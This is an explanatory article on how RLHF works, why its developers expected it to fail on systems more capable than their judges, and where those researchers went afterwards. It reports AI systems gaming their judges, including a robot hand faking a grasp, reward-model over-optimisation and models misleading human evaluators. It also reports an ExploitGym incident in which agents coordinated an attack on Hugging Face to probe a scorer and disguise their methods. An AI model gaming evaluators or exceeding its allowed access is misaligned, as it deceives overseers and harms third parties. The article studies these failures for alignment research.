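# Alignment researchers' turn from RLHF to oversight and interpretability

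## What RLHF is and how it was developed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a score written by a programmer. People compare outputs, a second network learns to predict which ones they would prefer, and the system is then trained to produce outputs that this network scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern version together in 2017. In January 2022, OpenAI made language models trained this way the default on its commercial API.

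RLHF came out of research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. Many of RLHF's developers worked on safety, and several later moved to one of two neighbouring fields, scalable oversight or interpretability. Researchers in scalable oversight look for methods that let people judge work they could not judge unaided, usually with help from AI. Interpretability researchers try to explain what a network does by the computations inside it, to learn things that its outputs alone do not reveal.

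### How the method works

For language, the starting point is a pretrained model: a network that has learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers usually train it a little further on examples that people have written. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, then describe three steps, which can repeat:

1. **Collect comparisons.** The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one.
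2. **Fit a reward model.** A second network, typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, trains on those choices until its numbers predict them.
3. **Optimise the policy.** "Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for the system that acts, here the language model. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty holds the policy near the model it started as.

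A system that learns by trial and error may need thousands of hours of practice, more than people can grade. RLHF therefore trains a network, the reward model, to predict the scores human graders would give, and this network can score every attempt quickly.

To turn choices into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two answers, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

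$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

Chess ratings work in much the same way: the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 1.5 and summary B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a person picks A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. This loss is $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31, if the person picks A, and $-\ln 0.27$, about 1.31, if the person picks B. Training on a choice of B pushes the gap to narrow about 2.7 times as strongly as training on a choice of A pushes it to widen. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would also give 0.73. Developers therefore have to fix the zero point by convention;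 Stiennon and colleagues shift the scores so that the human-written summaries in their data average zero.

The third step maximises a corrected score. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$,

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy now gives to the answer, $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

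With $\beta = 0.1$, if the policy has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to write summary A, the penalty is $0.1 \times \ln 20$, or about 0.3, which lowers A's score from 1.5 to about 1.2. If the policy has become a million times as likely to write A, the penalty is about 1.4 and A's corrected score falls to about 0.1. That is lower than the score of summary B, which stays at 0.5 because there is no drift to penalize.

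The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing into a single kind of answer. It also keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on, because the model's scores mean little outside that range. This constraint is weaker than it may look. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) note in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that the best possible policy under the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the one-point gap between A and B multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{10}$, or roughly 22,000. Small errors in the reward model can therefore greatly change what the policy writes.

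Developers have since found ways to skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly on the comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places these methods and RLHF in the same family of preference methods. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts with the older approach, covering Bradley–Terry reward models and PPO with a KL penalty before the direct methods.

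### Robots and video games, 2017

Training machines on human ratings was already an established idea when Christiano, Leike and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Earlier systems had handled small problems, often with hand-designed features. The new work combined the idea with deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a large neural network, and reduced the human input needed to a practical amount.

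Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task and then watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips. For each pair, they chose the clip that showed better behaviour, declared a tie, or passed. Each answer took three to five seconds. The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave these far more consistently than numerical ratings. They also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.73 in the example above to about 0.71. They withheld the task's real score from the learner and used it to measure the results.

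The experiments covered eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a jointed figure walk, and seven Atari games. With 700 human comparisons, the learner did nearly as well on the robotics tasks as ordinary reinforcement learning did with the true score. The games used 5,500 comparisons, and their results varied more. In the racing game Enduro, the learner with human feedback beat a standard algorithm that had the true score, because contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars, which the standard algorithm rarely managed by trial and error. In Qbert, the learner with human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because very short clips of that game are hard to judge. Each result with real human feedback comes from a single run, so the differences between games are somewhat uncertain.

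The best-remembered experiment taught Hopper, a simple simulated robot, to do a backflip. The simulator had no reward function for a backflip, and the researchers wanted to know whether human choices could replace one. Hopper learned to flip, land upright and flip again from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. Meanwhile, the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the work. The team also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a clumsier flip. The experiment was more a demonstration than a measurement, because the researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged the flip by eye.

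The method's low cost mattered as much as the flip. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 human labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) estimate in *Learning through human feedback*, their account of the joint project, that a person had to review only about 0.1% of the learner's behaviour.

The researchers had to keep collecting feedback throughout training, though. When they gathered all of it at the start, the reward model was trained only on early, clumsy play and had to extrapolate to everything later. On Pong this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but did not try to score, which led to endless rallies. The method was also limited by what the human judges could see. One simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be grasping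 the object.

### From games to language

Language was the natural next domain, since most of what people want from a machine is easier to express in words than in video. Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They brought the KL penalty into this line of work from earlier research on dialogue and music. The model's first task was to continue a passage of fiction in a given style. Labellers saw four continuations at a time and picked the best.

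Labellers preferred a model tuned on 5,000 such choices to the untuned one in 88% of cases when the target was a cheerful tone, and in 86% when it was vivid physical description. They also preferred it 77% of the time to a model trained to score well on an automatic sentiment classifier, which suggests that the human choices contained information the classifier lacked.

The method worked less well for summaries. With 60,000 labels, the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that hurried labellers were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy, and described a mismatch between the quality they wanted and what the labellers had assessed.

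Stiennon and colleagues therefore changed how they worked with labellers. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, and collected comparisons in large batches to check their quality before training on them. Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). The task was again to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons to the post authors' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

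Some of that advantage comes from length, since the tuned models wrote longer summaries, which cover more. Correcting for length reduces the advantage by about five percentage points. Stiennon and colleagues also varied how hard they optimised against an earlier reward model. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to what people preferred. This is over-optimisation, in which optimising a proxy too hard lowers the quality it was meant to measure.

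The third paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), extended the method from one task to nearly any task that a customer might type. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2020, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. The contractors first wrote example answers for the network to imitate. They then ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, which gave up to 36 pairwise comparisons for each prompt they read. Ouyang and colleagues also added a third term to the objective, a reward for predicting ordinary text well, because plain RLHF had made the model worse at some standard language tests.

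In the often-quoted main result, labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion, which had only been pretrained. The preference held even when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. The result does not extend to the 175-billion-parameter model that Ouyang and colleagues trained on human demonstrations and used as the common opponent for calculating every model's win rate. In direct comparisons at equal size, labellers chose the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT over plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and over GPT-3 with worked examples 71% of the time.

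RLHF also took little computing compared with pretraining. Tuning the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day), while pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the release as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product. Ryan Lowe led that effort, and his group later became a separate team, according to Paul Christiano's 2023 retrospective on his RLHF work.

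### Why safety researchers built it

Christiano and colleagues opened their 2017 paper with the problem of getting a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to write that goal as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot given a rough approximation may satisfy it without doing what people wanted. Demonstrating the task works only if a person can perform it, which may be impossible when the machine has many joints and a body unlike a human's. People can still recognise a good result, and RLHF requires only that ability. This made it obviously useful to safety researchers who worried about powerful systems pursuing badly specified goals.

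Before he joined OpenAI, Christiano was already looking for ways to supervise AI whose actions people would find hard to evaluate, and he told TIME that RLHF stood out as "a very early and natural step". The more ambitious schemes all depended on training from human judgement, which is costly to collect. Most of the machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 doubted that even a simple version of this training was practical, so he set out to show that it was. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and started the team that did the first language experiments, planned from the outset to move from RLHF to debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge.

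The papers support that account of motives, though he gave it in 2023, when RLHF had become famous and controversial and a participant might have been tempted to make the history neater. Ziegler and colleagues wrote in 2019 that language matters especially when a system must communicate with a person to get more accurate supervision. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were most interested in working on tasks people cannot easily evaluate, and suggested training AI systems to help with the evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues described RLHF as a building block in several proposals for aligning systems more capable than humans.

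Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that improving existing systems did not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman ones. They could not test whether InstructGPT was honest, because that required comparing its statements with its beliefs, and they had no way to read beliefs out of what they called "a big black box". Instead, they measured whether its statements were true.

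## Why RLHF was expected to fail on systems more capable than their judges

InstructGPT's labellers could usually tell a helpful email from a useless one. A proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, or a program too long to read in the time available, would have been harder. Safety researchers expected RLHF to break down on work like that, where a system produces more than its judges can check. Their argument has four premises:

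1. RLHF rewards a model for outputs that judges approve of, whether or not the outputs are good.
2. Judges miss some flaws.
3. A more capable model can produce more outputs that look right and are not.
4. A model that behaves well under evaluation may behave differently outside it.

Together these describe a failure of judgement and a failure of generalisation. Judgement fails when people reward an answer they would have rejected if they had understood it. Generalisation fails when a model that did well in training acts badly in situations training did not cover, which can happen even if the judges never make a mistake. Suppose a bank trains an AI system to approve payments, and a flawless auditor checks every decision during training. If no payment in training was large enough to be worth stealing, the auditor cannot tell from those checks how the system will handle one that is.

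Christiano's 2023 retrospective lists two problems with RLHF. People find it hard to predict an action's consequences, and a "treacherous turn" may do its damage before anyone can notice and reverse it. In a treacherous turn, a system that cooperates while it is weak or watched stops cooperating once it can get away with it. Christiano adds that developers would struggle to estimate the chance of one during training.

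Later research programmes divide roughly by which of these two failures they address. Debate and amplification (which splits a hard question into easier ones for AI assistants) address the failure of judgement by helping the judge. Research on latent knowledge mainly does the same, by trying to give the judge whatever information the model has about its answer. The failure of generalisation needs other methods. Candidates include adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train on them, and interpretability, which might let developers see why a model behaves well.

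### How missed flaws add up

Suppose a model writes 100 answers to hard questions, of which 10 are correct, and the judge accepts all 10. If the judge misses the flaws in 10% of the other 90, it accepts 9 of those too, so 9 of the 19 accepted answers (47%) are flawed. If it misses the flaws in 50%, it accepts 45 of them, so 45 of the 55 accepted answers (82%) are flawed.

Training reinforces the answers the judge approves. If the judge misses 10% of flawed answers, slightly more than half of the reinforced answers are correct, but if it misses 50%, less than a fifth are. Between these two cases, the approval rate rises from 19% to 55% with no increase in correct answers, so a developer who tracks only approval would think the model had become almost three times as good. The miss rate can also rise during training, because training favours flawed answers that get past the judge, and the remaining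 flaws are increasingly ones that judge cannot detect.

The result depends just as much on how often the model is right. If a better model gets 50 of the 100 answers right and the judge still misses half of the wrong ones, 25 of the 75 accepted answers are flawed, or a third. So a more capable model does not automatically make the result worse. Where a model can find the right answer and the judge can recognise it, giving that answer is a reliable way to win approval. The argument is strongest for questions where the model can't find the right answer, or where the right answer looks worse to the judge than a wrong one.

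### The robot hand

The earliest example of modern RLHF producing behavior that misled its human judges is from 2017, when a simulated hand only appeared to grasp an object. The judges had trouble seeing depth in flat video, and OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene as depth cues.

The hand was no more skilled than its judges, who could have spotted the trick at once from another angle. The example therefore supports the premise that judges miss flaws, but it doesn't settle whether they miss more when the system is more capable. It also shows that a system can mislead its judges without intending to, since the learner only had to stumble on a position that earned approval.

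When they announced and released the method on 13 June 2017, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray also described its limit in general terms, writing that the algorithm was "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what behaviors look correct". Christiano has since said that his doubts about judges and about treacherous turns date from 2015. The evidence for that earlier date is his own recollection, and the 2017 announcement supports only the doubt about judges.

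### Over-optimising the reward model

RLHF uses a reward model as a proxy for the judge's opinion, and the judge's opinion as a proxy for the truth. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when the reward model and the judge disagree.

Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements Gao and colleagues needed, so they replaced the human judge with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

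They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. They measured how far the policy had moved by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-$n$ the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives about 5.9 and choosing the best of 60,000 gives about 10. Two curves fitted the gold score, counted from the starting policy's average:

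$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how much early optimisation helps, and $\beta$ how quickly further optimisation reduces the gain. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and loses its whole gain at twice that distance. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score has risen by 1 at $d = 2$ and is back to its starting value at $d = 4$. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and loses its whole gain at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score cannot tell when the gold score has peaked.

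Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed or softened the decline, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The KL penalty made training settle earlier but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

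Collecting fresh feedback during training looks more promising. If developers retrain the reward model $k$ times during training, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the formula predicts an extra $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$ of gold score. This fits what Christiano and colleagues saw in Pong, where collecting all the feedback at the start led to endless rallies. Developers can apparently narrow much of the gap between reward model and judge without abandoning RLHF.

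One result counts against the scaling argument. When Gao and colleagues compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one, the larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. Its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between the proxy and gold scores. However, they tested only two sizes and thought neither policy was capable enough to actively manipulate a reward model. They expected that the curves might not hold for systems that could.

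The design also leaves out human error, because whatever the gold model prefers counts as correct. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They describe RLHF as a first step towards recursive reward modeling, in which models trained with RLHF help people evaluate more capable ones, and present this approach as a way to reduce human error. All three worked at OpenAI at the time, so the paper is further evidence from that period that people who developed RLHF expected to need something beyond it.

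Dropping the reward model does not prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's verdicts replacing the gold score. The curve had half the error of a simple quadratic in the KL divergence. Researchers have not settled how far developers can safely optimise on a given amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for dataset size, and describes accurate scaling laws as a goal not yet reached.

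### Misleading the judges themselves

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied the error that Gao and colleagues left out. They asked whether RLHF makes a model better at convincing people without making it better at the task. The worry was already familiar, and they cite a 2019 essay by Christiano for the idea that a method meant to control AI might leave people wrongly believing they are in control.

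In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The experimenters trained one version of the model with a reward model made for this task and another with a reward model made from chatbot users' general preferences. They then gave 35 paid evaluators, who could consult the passage, three minutes per question to decide whether the model was right. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

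| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any setting. The miss rate from the example of 100 answers, shown in the last column, rose by 18 to 24 points. In one reading setting, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

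The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests, so their mistakes were not simply due to less effort. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators accepted one that passed only 27% of the benchmark's full set of tests but rejected the pre-RLHF model's attempt, which passed 58%. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the faulty reward was the cause.

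The programming result is only loosely about human feedback, because Wen and colleagues lacked enough human ratings to train a reward model. They instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward imitated what their evaluators did in a pilot study, and it matched human verdicts almost as well as the humans' verdicts matched one another.

The reading result has a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models scored each answer from the question, the two options and the argument, without the passage. The model being trained was given only the first few hundred words of each passage, and by GPT-4o's assessment some 86–88% of these shortened passages did not contain enough information to settle the question. With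 so little information, the model could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could reward little except a plausible argument.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model, the full passages and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the pattern of rising reward with falling accuracy disappeared. It also disappeared when they kept the newer model but restored the shortened passages, although accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human evaluations, the task-specific setting or the programming training, in which about a third of the prompts had also been cut short.

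The original study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the reward models saw only part of the story because the study followed earlier work in which human judges had not seen all of it either. They reply that those judges had other aids, and that the original paper never mentions the choice.

Given this dispute, the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, because few developers would knowingly train a model to answer questions about text that neither it nor its reward model can read. It is somewhat better evidence that a model may learn to persuade when it is rewarded by a judge who cannot check its work, and people supervising a superhuman system might be in that position. Even so, the result with the newer model and shortened passages suggests that the effect does not always appear. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general worry,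 and one of them, Micah Carroll, had helped write the best-known survey of RLHF's limits.

### Which limits belong to RLHF

The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) sorts RLHF's problems by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy. It also separates tractable problems, which developers could reasonably address while still using RLHF, from fundamental ones, which would take a method that is no longer RLHF to overcome.

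The robot hand counts as a tractable problem on this scheme because its judges lacked information that someone could supply. Mistakes that judges make for lack of time or attention are also tractable. Casper and colleagues class two other problems as fundamental: people cannot evaluate difficult work well even with full information and plenty of time, and models can exploit the difference between what is good and what people rate highly. As evidence of the first, they cite an experiment in which evaluators with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries.

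By this standard, much of what Wen and colleagues found is tractable. The evaluators had too little time, with three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and the reward model had too little information because it did not see the passage. The experiment on summaries bears more directly on the fundamental claim, because more time was not enough. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between tractable and fundamental problems is not sharp, and which side a problem falls on depends partly on how much a developer will pay for each judgement.

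### Agents studying a scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing much more capable agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit known weaknesses in software, and had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, around 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

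The scorer was a program rather than a human rater, and the episode took place in an evaluation, so it cannot show that training on human approval produced the behaviour. It is still relevant to the premise that more capable systems find more ways past a judge. The agents already had a way to generate the required answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so many tried to make their methods look legitimate. OpenAI had not built that check. METR relied heavily on AI tools to read the records and describes those tools as often unreliable, which is a reason for some caution about the agents' motives.

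### Christiano's replies

Christiano accepts that simple RLHF should eventually run into trouble, but he disputes how soon and how surely. In his 2023 retrospective he argues that nearly all the objections apply only to systems beyond human level, and that nobody knows how far beyond that level the trouble would start. The timing matters because AI systems may transform alignment research before then, in which case RLHF has to work only until better methods are available.

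The experiments with human evaluators complicate Christiano's reply. Judges with three minutes to read a long passage can misjudge the output of a model much less capable than they are, so the model should be compared with the judgement that a developer pays for. Developers can improve that judgement by paying for more time, supplying missing information or hiring experts, and Christiano's reply is most convincing for tasks where those measures still work.

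He is also unconvinced by confident predictions of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to serve aims it plans to pursue later. He thinks the arguments make it plausible, perhaps even as likely as not, but do not justify 90% confidence, and that only experiments can settle the question. The experiments on the robot hand, over-optimisation and persuasion do not help settle it, because they all concern faulty approval. The ExploitGym agents do not fit the pattern well either, because they misbehaved during an evaluation, when a deceptively aligned model would be expected to behave well.

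Christiano also replies that RLHF can be improved in fundamental ways, such as feedback that combines human and AI work, and adversarial training to make good behaviour more robust. He thinks progress on such tractable problems could be enough to align systems somewhat beyond human level. His disagreement with Casper and colleagues is partly about what to call these methods. They would say that a sufficiently different method is no longer RLHF. Christiano sees continuity, because many of the proposed remedies still train a system on costly judgements of its behaviour and mainly change who makes those judgements and with what help.

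## Who left, who stayed and what they worked on next

Geoffrey Irving, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and John Schulman all helped build RLHF and worked at OpenAI. All five had left by the end of August 2024. There is little evidence that they left because they had rejected RLHF. That explanation is common because several of them had long expected RLHF to fall short on more capable systems.

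| Person | Role in RLHF | Move, with any reason given | Next agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Started the OpenAI team that first applied RLHF to language models | To DeepMind in October 2019; later to the UK AI Security Institute | Debate and other scalable oversight |
| Dario Amodei | Managed Christiano and co-wrote the 2017 paper | Left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic; second-hand accounts cite disputes over safety and leadership | Running a company that builds large models and studies their safety |
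| Paul Christiano | Led the 2017 work and later the language team | Left OpenAI at the start of 2021, mainly to return to theory | Founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC); then government, then OpenAI's nonprofit board |
| Jan Leike | Co-wrote the 2017 paper at DeepMind | To OpenAI in early 2021; to Anthropic in 2024, reportedly over OpenAI's attention to safety | Scalable oversight and automated alignment research |
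| John Schulman | Co-invented PPO and worked on InstructGPT | To Anthropic in August 2024, a choice he called personal; to Mira Murati's start-up in February 2025 | Alignment research, then the start-up |

### Irving and Christiano

Researchers could work on what should follow RLHF at OpenAI, and some had started before any of the five left. After the first results in 2017, Christiano planned to have RLHF working on language models in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of amplification by about the end of that year. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* he says both schedules were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. Before he left, his team had begun to study simple tasks in which people needed AI systems to solve parts of the problem.

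Irving was the first to leave OpenAI. He joined DeepMind in October 2019, soon after his team had finished its first RLHF project on language, and circulated a memo there arguing for scaling up language models. Christiano mentions the move in his history of the work but gives no reason for it. Irving had planned to move on to debate throughout his time building RLHF at OpenAI, so that plan alone can't explain why he left. He has since moved to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their safety.

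Christiano took over Irving's team and ran it until the start of 2021. He told TIME in 2023 that "definitely the biggest thing" behind his departure was wanting to return to theoretical research. His doctorate was in learning theory, the mathematics of what a system can learn from data, and he considered theory his natural strength. He had spent four years on experiments largely because little experimental work on alignment existed and he thought he could help get it started.

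He also gave two smaller reasons. Several of his collaborators were leaving to found Anthropic at about the same time, which gave him more reason to work with people outside OpenAI and less reason to stay. He had also thought a little about policy, and expected AI companies to need outside pressure to behave responsibly. He wanted some of that pressure to come from people nobody would see as partisans of a lab.

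ARC, the nonprofit he founded in Berkeley, did theoretical alignment research and developed tests for dangerous capabilities in AI models. By 2023 it had evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic, so he was still working with both groups after he left.

Neither Christiano nor Irving could have left OpenAI in reaction to RLHF's success as a product, because the company made InstructGPT the default on its API a year after Christiano left and more than two years after Irving did. Christiano could have been reacting to OpenAI's general commercial direction, since the company opened its API to customers in June 2020, but that would be a disagreement with the company and not with RLHF.

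OpenAI's standard exit agreement in those years restricted what former staff could say against the company. In September 2026, when critics of his board appointment asked, Christiano confirmed that he had signed it. The agreement is a good reason not to infer much from any silence about internal disputes, but a weaker reason to doubt his defence of RLHF, which he volunteered at length two years after leaving. It also did not keep him from writing in 2022 that OpenAI had sped up AI development and had not adequately considered the downsides.

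### The group that founded Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. His co-founders included his sister Daniela Amodei, who had overseen OpenAI's safety and policy teams, and Jack Clark, its policy director. Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of GPT-3, and Chris Olah, the head of interpretability, also left for Anthropic.

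People with second-hand knowledge attribute the split to strong disagreements with OpenAI's leadership, mostly about safety, and to Amodei's dissatisfaction with how the company was run. They often admit how little they know, and one warned that he might be completely wrong. Christiano, who was closer to events, has said that many safety-minded staff objected to decisions that sped up AI development, and that this was related to many of the departures, though not directly to his own.

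None of this is a complaint about RLHF. Amodei had been one of its strongest backers at OpenAI. In 2017 Christiano considered using feedback generated by a program in the first experiments, and Amodei persuaded him to use real people immediately. Two years later Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough for people to discuss their values with it and give it feedback. He also led the scaling work that produced GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some of Anthropic's founders had worked on both safety and large models, so the split was not simply between safety researchers and the people who built those models.

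Anthropic then set up its own RLHF pipeline. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and believes that RLHF did a great deal to speed up commercial AI, noted this while arguing with Christiano in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He wrote that Anthropic was the only capabilities-focused lab besides OpenAI to have done so before ChatGPT, and he left it out of his argument because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Anthropic is the most useful case for judging whether the staff who came from OpenAI had rejected RLHF, because they were free to choose their methods at a new company and kept this one.

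*Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (Hilton, 2022) gives the best-known numbers on the split. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, wanted to correct the belief that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers had left for Anthropic. He wrote that, apart from interpretability, the main group working on alignment at the end of 2020 was the Reflection team, which had seven members. By August 2022, four of them still worked at OpenAI and none worked at Anthropic. Christiano was among the three who had gone elsewhere.

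Critics who replied to Hilton accepted the numbers but objected to the impression they left. The count covers only one team. It omits Amodei, who had managed safety research before his promotion, and Olah's team, although Hilton says separately that most interpretability research at OpenAI stopped after the split. A team leader's departure also counts the same as a new recruit's. Hilton later added a note that the figure was not meant to give a complete picture.

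Six people wrote the 2017 paper, and half of them eventually worked at Anthropic. Amodei and Brown co-founded it, and Leike joined in 2024. Most of the team working on RLHF day to day in 2020 stayed for at least another year and a half, but several of the senior people who had started or sponsored the work left.

Hilton was an OpenAI employee when he wrote the post, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had reviewed a draft. In March 2026 he added that many of its claims about OpenAI were no longer true and that he had abandoned many of its opinions. He also warned that the company's leaders had a strong tendency to make misleading statements. The headcount is more reliable than the rest of the post because anyone can check seven names, but his favourable remarks about the leadership's motives in 2022 are now weak evidence.

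### Leike and Schulman

Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021, as Christiano was leaving, and took over the team Christiano had led. The two had been co-authors on the 2017 project, which Leike worked on from DeepMind. His move is hard to reconcile with the idea that RLHF's developers abandoned it, because his new team was about to use the method in OpenAI's products.

Hilton says that some alignment researchers at OpenAI in 2022 were trying to make the company's current models behave as well as possible, while others worked on what he calls scalable alignment, looking for ways to align models that people could no longer supervise. The teams worked closely together, and their recent output included InstructGPT, a system that answered questions by searching the web, summaries of whole books, and models that criticised their own answers. He estimated that about 30 researchers worked on alignment,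 100 on capabilities and 15 on policy, so alignment would be roughly a fifth of the research staff. One critic, who thought projects such as InstructGPT were really capabilities research, guessed that nearer 10 people worked on safety. On either estimate, OpenAI still had people trying to get beyond RLHF after the departures of 2020 and 2021.

Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, while he was co-leading the Superalignment team, its programme for controlling systems smarter than people. According to a second-hand account in *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster*, he left because he was concerned that the company was not taking safety seriously enough. The article also reports that Andrea Vallone, a senior safety researcher at OpenAI, later followed him to Anthropic to work under him.

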